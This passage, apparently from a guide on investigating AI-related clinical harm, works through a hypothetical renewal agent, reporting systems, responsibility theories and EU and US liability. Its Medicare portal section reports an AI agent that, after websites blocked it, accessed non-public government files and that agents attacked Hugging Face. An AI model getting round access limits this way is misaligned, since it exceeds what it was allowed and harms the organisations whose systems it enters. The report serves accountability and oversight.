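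| Monday 09:14 | The agent reads the newest result in the chart, a 4.4 from seven months earlier | Agent's log |
| Monday 09:15 | The check passes the renewal | Check's log |
| Monday 09:16 | A clinician approves it | Approval record |
| Monday 09:17 | The clinic sends the order | Clinic and pharmacy |
| Monday 13:04 | The 5.9 reaches the chart | Health record system |
| Monday 15:30 | The pharmacy dispenses the tablets | Pharmacy |

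Clocks in different organisations can differ by several minutes, so the investigator should compare them using an event that both organisations logged, such as the order at 09:17.

The 5.9 wasn't in the chart when the clinician looked, but the chart lists each result under the date of the sample. An investigator who opens it after the collapse therefore sees a 5.9 dated Friday and a renewal dated Monday, and could wrongly blame her for ignoring the result.

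The 5.9 arrived almost two and a half hours before the pharmacy dispensed the tablets, so the clinic could still have cancelled the order. But no software compared new results with open orders.

The next step is to compare each event with the policy that applied that Monday, which may differ from today's. The protocol limits the age and level of the "latest" potassium result. The renewal complied if that means the latest result in the chart, but broke the protocol if it means the latest the laboratory had released. The check used the first meaning because it had access only to the chart. The clinic needs to define "latest" and hold renewals whenever the laboratory connection is down.

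### Four explanations

At least four things could have led to the renewal, and each would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing laboratory feed | The laboratory released the 5.9 before the renewal, but the chart received it afterwards | The 5.9 was in the chart when the agent read it |
| Model error | The chart returned 5.9, but the agent's proposal used 4.4 | The chart returned only 4.4 |
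| Failed check | The check has no entry for the order, or passed it with the 5.9 available | The check applied its rule correctly to the data it had |
| Uninformed approval | The screen showed only "potassium normal", or the clinician approved within two seconds | The screen showed the value and date, and she had time to read them |

The evidence points to the missing feed as the cause. The agent correctly reported the potassium value in its data, 4.4, and the check applied its rule. Both took the value from the same copy of the laboratory's data, so one broken connection made both unreliable. The stored screen shows that the clinician could see the value and its date but could not see that the clinic had received no results since Friday night.

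Often more than one explanation is true. If the 5.9 had been in the chart and the agent had misread it, a working check would have held the order. A harmful renewal would then mean that both the model and the check had failed, and the clinic would need to repair both. Similarly, if the screen had shown only "potassium normal", the clinic would need to fix the screen as well as the feed.

The investigator should also consider less obvious causes. Nian and colleagues point out that an agent serving several users through shared memory can apply one user's data to another, even when there is no attacker. If the 4.4 belonged to a different patient, the agent's log should contain a reference to that patient's result.

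The clinic can test its conclusion by rerunning the stored case with the 5.9 in place of the 4.4. If the agent and the check both stop the renewal almost every time, a working feed would probably have prevented it.

None of this proves that the renewal caused the collapse. The woman may still have been finishing her old bottle, so the family should keep the tablets for staff to count. A salt substitute or failing kidneys could also have raised her potassium. The renewal would still have been a mistake, but the clinic shouldn't tell her it caused her injury before checking.

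### Other patients, and the report

Once the clinic knows the cause, it can search for everyone the fault affected, including people who feel well. In the case of the missing feed, those are the patients whose prescriptions were renewed between Friday 22:00 and Monday 13:04 while a new result was waiting at the laboratory. The search has to cover every drug that requires blood tests. Suppose 140 prescriptions for these drugs were renewed in that period, 22 of the patients had a result waiting, and three of those results were outside the limits. Staff would phone those three patients first.

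If the model was at fault, staff would instead need to check every renewal since the faulty version went live. They should also look at proposals that clinicians refused or changed in earlier weeks. Di Palma and colleagues treat disagreement between a clinician and an AI system as a diagnostic signal, and a cluster of refusals might have revealed the fault before anyone was hurt.

The clinic should report the incident before the investigation is finished. In a short first notice, it can tell the patient, the supplier and any relevant regulator what happened, what it has stopped and what it doesn't yet know. The supplier's other customers may have the same fault, and they can't protect their patients from it until they hear of it.

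### The Medicare portal case

A 2026 case in Australia shows how long detection and notification can take when no patient is visibly harmed. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research public spending on medicines. On 18 June, after websites blocked its access to some data, the agent opened non-public files on a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, didn't notice.

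Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. It dates the breach to 19 June because it uses Australian time. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives 11 August as the date of discovery and 84 days as the delay before OpenAI told the government. The delay breaks down as follows:

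| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's discovery of it on 11 August | 54 days |
| From the discovery to OpenAI's email on 10 September | 30 days |
| From the email's arrival until someone at Services Australia saw it | About 36 hours |
| From the email to confirmation of the security weakness | 5 days |
| From the email until the prime minister's office and national cyber officials knew | 9 days |

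The longest delay was in detection, although OpenAI had records of the agent's work from the start. The company found the breach while reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" from the past. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, it began looking for misaligned activity after its agents attacked the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. So OpenAI found the Medicare case the way the clinic finds its other affected patients, by searching old records after a different incident. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

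ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the 30 days between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts". Validation had some value, since a mistaken report about its own agent would have wasted the government's time. But Services Australia still had to confirm the weakness itself, and did so within five days of receiving the email. A preliminary notice in August would have let both sides investigate at the same time. If the supplier of a renewal agent took 30 days to validate a fault, patients could take a third of a 90-day supply in the meantime.

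OpenAI also sent its email to a public inbox for security tips, which Services Australia checked once a day. A clinic and its supplier can avoid this problem by naming an incident contact on each side and phoning as well as writing.

### Who held the evidence

OpenAI had the records of its agent's instructions and actions, while Services Australia had the portal's records. Neither could see the other's records without asking, and the government didn't know about the incident until September.

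OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, and offered to supply supporting evidence. The reliability of that statement depends on the quality of the records and the search behind it. ITPro also reports that the portal didn't contain individual private data, which is stronger reassurance. The government began its own forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber intelligence agency.

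Early statements about other sites were harder to reconcile. In September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the agents' contact with three more Australian sites appeared to be normal use of public information. One belonged to the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. But the state's premier, Chris Minns, has said that an OpenAI agent accessed a research database there, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). The two men may have been describing different events.

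White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised for the breach and described new safeguards at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Infobae reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected contact with the internet. Kwon said this had enabled OpenAI to notify New South Wales within 48 hours of another improper access. That would be much faster than 84 days, but it is the company's own account of a single case.

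At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar cases on Australian sites. This finding also came from a company searching its own records. Both companies acknowledged to parliament that they could currently choose whether to tell the government, and said they would welcome a legal duty to report, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

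On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. Under the third, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's blog post *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Several outlets overstated this, reporting that companies would have to report such incidents. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. It published the recommendations without the review's findings, so outsiders still can't compare OpenAI's account with what investigators found.

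HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregated news report, says the federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they hadn't opened a criminal investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also says that companies that report promptly are likely to get some protection from penalties under the new law. That protection would be sensible. OpenAI found this breach by choosing to search its old records, and a company has a reason not to search if it expects only punishment for what it finds.

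### When the logs are missing

If the clinic's supplier deleted the agent's log before anyone asked for it, the investigator can still recover a good deal from other organisations. The laboratory's records show when it released the 5.9, and the pharmacy's records show what order it received and when. The health record system may have logged each chart the agent opened, and the model's provider may have usage records that show which version was running. The clinician may remember the screen, though her memory of one approval among hundreds is weak evidence.

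These sources could establish the missing feed without the agent's log, because other records show when the result was released and when it arrived. If the 5.9 was already in the chart, they couldn't rule out a model error, since only the agent's log would show what the agent did with the number. The final report should therefore mark which events were recorded at the time, which the investigator inferred and which people recalled from memory.

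Nian and colleagues describe implicit execution tracing, a technique that can recover part of what several agents did from the text they produced. As each agent writes, the software uses a secret key to shift its word choices slightly, in a pattern too faint for a reader to notice. An auditor with the keys later moves a window along the finished text, scores each stretch against every agent's pattern, and looks for the points where the best match changes.

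The tests used groups of four to six agents, arranged in a chain, a star or a tree. In ordinary conditions, the method attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. The passages it identified overlapped with the true ones by 81% to 84%, and it scored between 0.91 and 0.95 for recovering the order of the agents' passages. It recovered that order from the final text alone, so it didn't show which agents had sent messages to which.

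Performance was much worse when the researchers removed all agent identifiers. The method then attributed text to the right agent in 21.51% to 24.45% of cases, compared with 0% to 4.17% for the comparison methods. Nian and colleagues call this result "non-trivial", although choosing at random among four to six agents would be right about 17% to 25% of the time if the score simply counts correct choices. The comparison methods scored far below that range, which suggests a stricter measure. Because the method was wrong in more than three cases out of four, an investigator can use its result only as a lead, and it would be unfair to hold a supplier responsible on that basis.

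The clinic also has to embed the patterns before the incident, so the method can't help with text from an agent that never used them. It can't show whether an action complied with policy, and it can't repair an altered record. It would be most useful for a long document that several agents wrote, such as a discharge summary with a false statement about potassium. The renewal order contains little more than a drug, a dose and a number of days, which is probably too little text for any pattern to show.

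### Would anyone report it as an AI incident?

The investigation starts only if someone connects the collapse with the renewal. To the hospital doctor, lisinopril is enough to explain the woman's high potassium, so there is no particular reason to ask who renewed the prescription, and the chart may not show that an agent was involved. The doctor might report a drug reaction or nothing.

The main US system for reports on medical devices is MAUDE, a public FDA database. Manufacturers have to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and hospitals have to report deaths and serious injuries. Doctors' offices are exempt. If the renewal agent doesn't count as a medical device, its supplier doesn't have to report there.

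Even when someone files a report, it may not show whether AI played a part. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues read 429 reports about devices with AI functions and judged 108 (25%) to be potentially related to AI. Another 148 (34%) didn't contain enough information to tell. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic and colleagues, 2025) examined MAUDE's data on roughly 950 such devices and concluded that the system is insufficient for assessing their safety.

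The reports still have some uses. In *More than algorithms*, Lyell and colleagues (2023) analysed 266 safety events and found that most involved problems with the data going into the device. The clinic's missing laboratory feed is a fault of this kind, and a reporter who thinks of an AI incident only as a wrong answer from a model could easily leave it out.

Counting injuries doesn't solve the problem, because many would happen anyway. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 patients on lisinopril develop dangerously high potassium over some period, and a faulty agent raises the number to 25. Chance alone often produces a difference that large, so someone watching the total wouldn't notice the five extra injuries.

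In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommended that hospitals report AI-related safety events confidentially to independent bodies. Such reporting would help hospitals learn from one another's incidents, but it is voluntary and depends on someone suspecting that AI played a part.

A clinic can also search for harm without waiting for a report. Each month it could list the patients who had an AI-assisted renewal and then went to hospital or had a potassium level above 6.0, and open the decision record for each one. The clinic would have found the woman in this example this way even if nobody at the hospital had asked about the renewal. The search needs the hospital's admission data, so a clinic planning this should arrange access before it switches the agent on.

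## Deciding who is responsible for harm

Suppose a tablet count shows that the woman who collapsed had started her new bottle of lisinopril, and her doctors rule out other causes of her high potassium. The clinic now knows that the renewal injured her and that a broken laboratory connection let it through. When her family asks who is responsible, they could mean any of four things.

| Kind of responsibility | Question | Who usually decides | What the log leaves open |
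|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | What led to the injury? | Investigators | Little, if the log is complete |
| Professional | Did each clinician meet the standards of the profession? | A licensing board | What a competent clinician would have noticed |
| Legal | Who must pay compensation or face a penalty? | Courts and regulators | Which duties each party owed, and whether it breached them |
| Moral | Who deserves blame? | No single body | What each person knew and could have done differently |

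The log would be the same whether the clinic's manager had refused to pay for an outage alarm or had never heard of one. The missing alarm contributed equally to the injury in both cases, but the manager who refused deserves more blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that it makes no sense to blame someone who could not have avoided an accident by acting differently. An earlier edition notes that people often confuse responsibility with legal liability. A clinic can owe compensation for an employee's mistake even if its managers did nothing wrong.

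### Many hands

Computers made it hard to assign blame long before AI agents existed. Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996) describes four barriers to accountability. The best known is "many hands", where so many people contribute to a system that each seems to have done or known too little to deserve blame for the result. In the renewal case, an engineer set up the laboratory connection, a product team let the pre-action check read only the chart, a manager left the weekend without technical cover, and a clinician approved the order. Each can truthfully say that the patient would have been safe if someone else had done more.

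The other barriers are that developers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and companies own software while disclaiming liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits all four for machine learning. For example, a supplier treats a bug as inevitable if it dismisses a misread potassium result as a "hallucination" that every model produces, even if a simple check would have caught the error.

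Nissenbaum wanted clear standards of care for developers, and strict liability for some software, including software with a large effect on people's lives. Under strict liability, a producer pays for the harm its defective product causes, even if the producer took reasonable care.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, made a stronger claim in 2004: for some machines, nobody can fairly be responsible. The argument runs as follows:

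1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose what to do.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manual tells the operator what to expect. The operator answers for normal use, and the manufacturer answers if the machine departs from its specification.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
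4. Holding either of them responsible would therefore be unjust. But society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in tissue samples. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms, which can still greatly distress patients. Matthias argues that having an expert verify each diagnosis would not solve the problem, because the program is meant for places that have no expert.

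Matthias's argument only partly applies to a renewal agent. His clearest cases are machines that keep learning in use, whereas a typical language model's parameters change only when the supplier updates it, and the supplier can test the update first. But Matthias also objected that nobody can inspect what a neural network has learned. That is still largely true, and the clinic can't predict which patient's chart the agent will misread.

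An organisation can accept responsibility for an AI agent's errors in advance. A clinic can measure how often the agent is wrong, decide that the benefits justify the risk, and commit to explaining errors and compensating for them. Matthias's account of ordinary machines includes a similar idea: an operator who starts a machine according to its specification "signals her acceptance" of responsibility. In a footnote, Matthias rejects statistics as an answer for learning machines because an error rate does not guarantee that any particular result is right. Hospitals cannot guarantee that their surgeons will make no mistakes either, but they are still held responsible for those mistakes.

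This reply settles who must explain the harm and pay for it, but it doesn't always identify someone to blame. If the agent makes an error that nobody could have foreseen, the family may get an explanation and compensation but find nobody who did wrong. Matthias points out that society already treats some accidents this way and spreads their cost through taxes and insurance.

Whoever accepts responsibility must also be able to fulfil it. A start-up with no money can't compensate an injured patient, and a junior clinician whose contract makes her "responsible for all AI output" can't change the agent's settings. A clinic has not knowingly accepted the risk if the supplier conceals the error rate.

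### The nearest person

There is often a danger that the wrong person will be blamed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the people who operate automated systems to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a US nuclear plant. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. They had no direct gauge for an important water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe but kept the reactor running. News reports nevertheless focused on human error.

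Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while the software was driving. The safety driver was looking down. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. In 2023 the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Blame sometimes falls on the machine instead of its operator. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians had no way of seeing the malfunction, and because by the time the accidents became public, investigators had spent months on the case and traced the fault to the manufacturer. A clinic should therefore avoid naming a culprit in its first notice of an incident.

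Elish chose these cases to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often it applies. They also concern public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. The operators at Three Mile Island did make mistakes, so an investigator still has to work out how much control each person had.

The clinician who approved the lisinopril could easily become a crumple zone, because the chart makes it look as if she ignored the 5.9.

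### The nurse and the medicine cabinet

A medication error at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee tests Elish's idea in a case that involved no AI. In December 2017 a nurse, RaDonda Vaught, went to an electronic medicine cabinet for Versed, a sedative, for a 75-year-old patient, Charlene Murphey. She typed "VE", but the cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. She used the override function, which gives access to drugs that a pharmacist has not yet approved for the patient, and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. She injected it and left. Murphey stopped breathing, and died the next day.

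The cabinet's log recorded the override and Vaught's identity, so there was little doubt about what she had done, and she admitted the mistake. She had also missed several warnings, including one on the vial's cap. The drug she took was a powder that needed mixing, which should have alerted her because Versed is a liquid.

The log contained much less information about why the error was so easy to make. Vaught told the state nursing board that staff used overrides every day. A hospital safety officer testified that the cabinets had technical problems that year, but that the hospital had resolved them weeks earlier. The area where Vaught gave the injection had no barcode scanner to check the drug against the patient's order.

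Federal inspectors from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services investigated in 2018 and found that the hospital had failed to keep patients safe and had not reported the death to the state as required. The agency threatened to end the hospital's Medicare payments, then accepted a plan of correction. The hospital settled privately with the family, and prosecutors did not charge it. The nursing board revoked Vaught's licence in 2021. In March 2022 a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and the judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

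The case supports only part of Elish's idea. Vaught had more control than the phrase "crumple zone" suggests, since she could have read the label and stayed with the patient. But the consequences were very unequal. Vaught, who made the last mistake, lost her career and faced prison, while the organisation that designed the system had to write a plan.

Logging contributed to this imbalance. The cabinet's log recorded every drug a nurse removed and her name, but not who had decided to make a paralysing drug available by override. The renewal agent's log has the same bias if it records each approval but not who decided to limit the check to the chart. A clinic that wants fair investigations should record design decisions, with names, dates and reasons, as carefully as it records user actions.

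### Product liability in the European Union

European law now makes it easier to hold the supplier to account. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces product liability rules from 1985, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The directive expressly covers software, including AI systems that run in the cloud. It imposes strict liability for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and for some damage to property and data.

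The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. Two sets of rules make this easier.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. A patient could use such an order to get the log of her renewal and the tests of the version that produced it.

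Article 10 lets the court presume some of what she would otherwise have to prove, though the manufacturer can rebut each presumption:

- The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm.
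- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely.

The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the manufacturer has. A manufacturer that lawfully deleted its log after six months could argue it had nothing to hand over, and the patient would then have to rely on the presumption for complex cases. The AI Omnibus also weakens the incentive to keep logs for now. The directive's recitals treat the absence of legally required logging as a breach that can trigger the presumption of defect, but the AI Act's logging duty won't apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028.

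In the lisinopril case, the supplier might say that the clinic's broken connection caused the harm. The directive requires courts to consider how a product behaves with other products it will foreseeably be connected to, so the patient could reply that a safe renewal agent should detect when the laboratory feed has failed. If the court agreed that this was a defect, the supplier would owe her full compensation even if the clinic was also at fault. The supplier could then try to recover part of the money from the clinic.

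The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An agent that a clinic installed in 2025 stays under the old rules, although a substantial update can count as a new release. Member states had until the same date to pass national laws that put the directive into effect. Until their own country has done so, patients generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025, which then went to parliament.

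Claims against the clinic or the clinician mostly fall under national negligence law, where the patient usually has to prove fault. The European Commission proposed a companion directive to make such claims easier when AI is involved, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Claims in American courts

The United States has no equivalent federal law on AI injuries. Health lawyer Alaap Shah says in PYMNTS's *Hospitals Can’t Outsource AI Accountability* (2026) that existing laws apply to AI even though lawmakers did not write them for it. An injured patient has three main routes, and the details vary by state.

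In a malpractice claim, the patient has to show that the clinician fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. The clinician in the lisinopril case approved a renewal based on a seven-month-old result, which the protocol allowed, so the claim against her looks weak. It would be stronger if the screen had warned her that the laboratory feed was down.

**Claims against the clinic or hospital.** An employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence. In many states it can also be liable for its own negligence, an idea that spread after an Illinois court decided *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* in 1965. The woman's lawyers would ask why nobody noticed from Friday night until Monday that no results were arriving. This is probably the best of her three claims because it targets the failure the investigation found.

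Under product liability law, the patient can claim that the supplier designed the agent badly or failed to warn of its limits. Courts have often been reluctant to treat software as a product, although that may be changing. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over a chatbot app to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an early ruling that does not bind other courts. Manufacturers of drugs and devices can argue that they had to warn only the doctor. That argument is much weaker if the supplier sells an agent that renews prescriptions with no doctor involved. Utah's pilot of such an agent has left liability unsettled.

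A patient who sues only the clinician may lose even though several organisations contributed to her injury. She also might not know whom to sue until she has seen the records.

### The nH Predict case

The best-known American lawsuit over AI in health coverage is *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. In November 2023 the families of patients in the insurer's Medicare Advantage plans, private plans within the public insurance programme for older people, sued the company in federal court in Minnesota. The lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home.

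The families allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement to cut off payment too early. UnitedHealth denies this. It says the tool helps staff and families plan care, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

The complaint also alleges a 90% error rate, because patients who appealed won about nine times in ten. Many news reports repeated that figure without explaining that it covers only appealed denials, so it doesn't measure how often the tool was wrong. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If 100,000 patients received denials, 200 appealed and 180 won, nobody would know whether the other 99,800 denials were right. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the overall error rate could be much lower. Wrongly denying care to even a small share of those who never appealed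 would still be serious.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims under state law because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue, and excused the families from first completing Medicare's slow appeals process. He did not decide whether nH Predict was inaccurate or whether UnitedHealth had let it decide cases.

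The contract claim survived because UnitedHealth's documents promised members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and did not mention AI. The court can therefore examine whether the company kept this promise without judging each patient's medical need. A clinic that tells patients "a clinician reviews every renewal" is making a similar statement, and its approval records should show that the statement is true.

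### Dividing the duties beforehand

Courts decide who pays after someone has been hurt. An organisation can settle much of who answers for what before then.

Bagave and colleagues propose a three-tier framework. At the product tier, each organisation answers for what it supplies, such as the data, the model or the treatment plan. At the process tier, it answers for how it did the work, which it can show through records and audits. At the decision tier, they want clinicians and AI developers to be jointly accountable. They argue that responsibility requires both control over a decision and an understanding of it, and that a clinician who relies on an opaque model has less of each.

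They also observe that different bodies oversee hospitals, developers and data, and that none oversees the whole chain. But patients experience the chain as one system. Di Palma and colleagues describe interviews about a tool that predicts postpartum depression. The patients, health professionals and developers interviewed wanted it to be clearer who was responsible for errors and follow-up.

Joint accountability would discourage a supplier from leaving the clinician with all the blame. But it could recreate the problem of many hands, because two parties who share a duty can each assume that the other is performing it. Bagave and colleagues have not tested the framework in practice, and they leave open how much accountability the parties should share. One way to share it comes from compensation law, where a patient can often collect the full amount from any one of several jointly liable parties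 and leave them to divide the cost among themselves.

For daily work, each duty should have one named owner. For the renewal agent, the list might look like this:

| Duty | Owner | Evidence that the owner did it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold renewals while the laboratory feed is down | Clinic's head of IT | Alarm log and outage tests |
| Set the potassium limit and define "latest result" | Medical director | Signed and dated protocol |
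| Test each new version and announce it in advance | Supplier's head of clinical safety | Test report and notice |
| Check the evidence for each proposal | Approving clinician | Approval record and stored screen |
| Give clinicians enough time to check | Clinic manager | Caseloads and results of seeded errors |
| Stop the agent when something looks wrong | Senior clinician on duty | Log of stops and rehearsals |
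| Explain any harm to the patient | Medical director | Dated note of the conversation |

In the lisinopril case, the head of IT would have to explain why renewals continued during the outage. If the clinic had refused to pay for an alarm, the head of IT could in turn be blamed for someone else's decision. The clinic should therefore record requests for money or staff and who refused them, so that whoever refused is held responsible.

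### Contracts and insurance

A duty table binds the supplier only if it is part of the contract. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry coalition that advises the US government on threats to the sector, warns in its *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) that AI vendors shift risk to healthcare organisations through one-sided terms. The guide recommends that contracts require advance notice of changes and joint validation, and it includes sample wording.

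The guide also grades AI systems by the harm they could do. If a clinician reviews every proposal from a renewal agent, the agent would probably have "medium" impact. If the clinic let it send orders without review, its impact could become "critical", the highest of the four levels, because it would be making near-autonomous decisions about patients' safety. The contract should treat that change of setting as a new use that needs fresh approval. Even the medium grade is justified only if the clinician's review catches errors, which is doubtful given how many errors human reviewers miss.

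A contract can move costs between the clinic and the supplier, but it can't normally take away the patient's right to sue. Suppose the supplier has agreed to reimburse the clinic for harm its software causes, up to one year's fees of $60,000. If a court orders the clinic to pay the patient $2 million for such harm, the cap would leave the clinic and its insurer to pay the other $1.94 million.

Insurance makes it more likely that the patient gets paid, but the clinic has to check what its policies cover. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for many US insurers, has offered optional wording that excludes generative AI harm from general liability policies. Malpractice cover is separate and may depend on whether a licensed professional made the decision. If no clinician reviews a renewal, the clinic should get the insurer to confirm in writing that it would pay.

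A settlement can prevent the patient from getting an explanation if it requires both sides to keep quiet. The clinic can avoid this by committing in advance to tell patients what happened, whatever its insurer later agrees to pay.

### Do good records invite lawsuits?

Some clinicians fear that detailed records will mainly help lawyers. A log showing each result a doctor opened, and for how many seconds, gives a claimant plenty to criticise. Doctors might respond by ordering unnecessary tests or refusing sound AI proposals so that nobody can accuse them of carelessness.

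Fear of lawsuits changes what doctors do. *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment* (Studdert et al., 2005) found that 93% of 824 Pennsylvania specialists said they practised defensively. The survey covered worried doctors during a crisis over insurance costs, so it may overstate the problem. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) provides better evidence, using the fact that US service members treated at military hospitals could not sue. It found that immunity from lawsuits reduced the cost of inpatient care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

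AI advice could create a new form of defensive practice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked roughly 2,000 US adults to judge doctors in hypothetical cases. Participants judged a doctor more favourably for accepting AI advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. A clinician who knows that the log will record her disagreement may approve a proposal she doubts. That would undermine the independent judgement that makes her review useful.

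But poor records don't reliably prevent lawsuits, since patients also sue to find out what happened. In 2001, the University of Michigan's health system began investigating errors, telling patients about them and offering compensation when it was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) reported in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* that new lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in the state, so the programme may not have caused the whole drop. Still, the results are evidence against the fear that openness leads to many more lawsuits.

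Records also protect staff. Without the stored screen, the clinician in the lisinopril case would have had only her memory to counter a chart that made her look careless. The subpostmasters in the Horizon case were in a similar position.

The objection is a good reason to limit what the clinic records about its staff and who can see it, but it does not justify leaving out which potassium result the agent read or what the screen displayed. The clinic can keep those facts in the decision record, which the patient and the clinician can both obtain, and put its candid discussion of the causes in a separate report. A 2005 US federal law keeps many such reports out of court if the clinic prepares them for a registered patient safety organisation. The law does not protect the original records, so a clinic can't hide the facts of an injury by attaching those records to its analysis.
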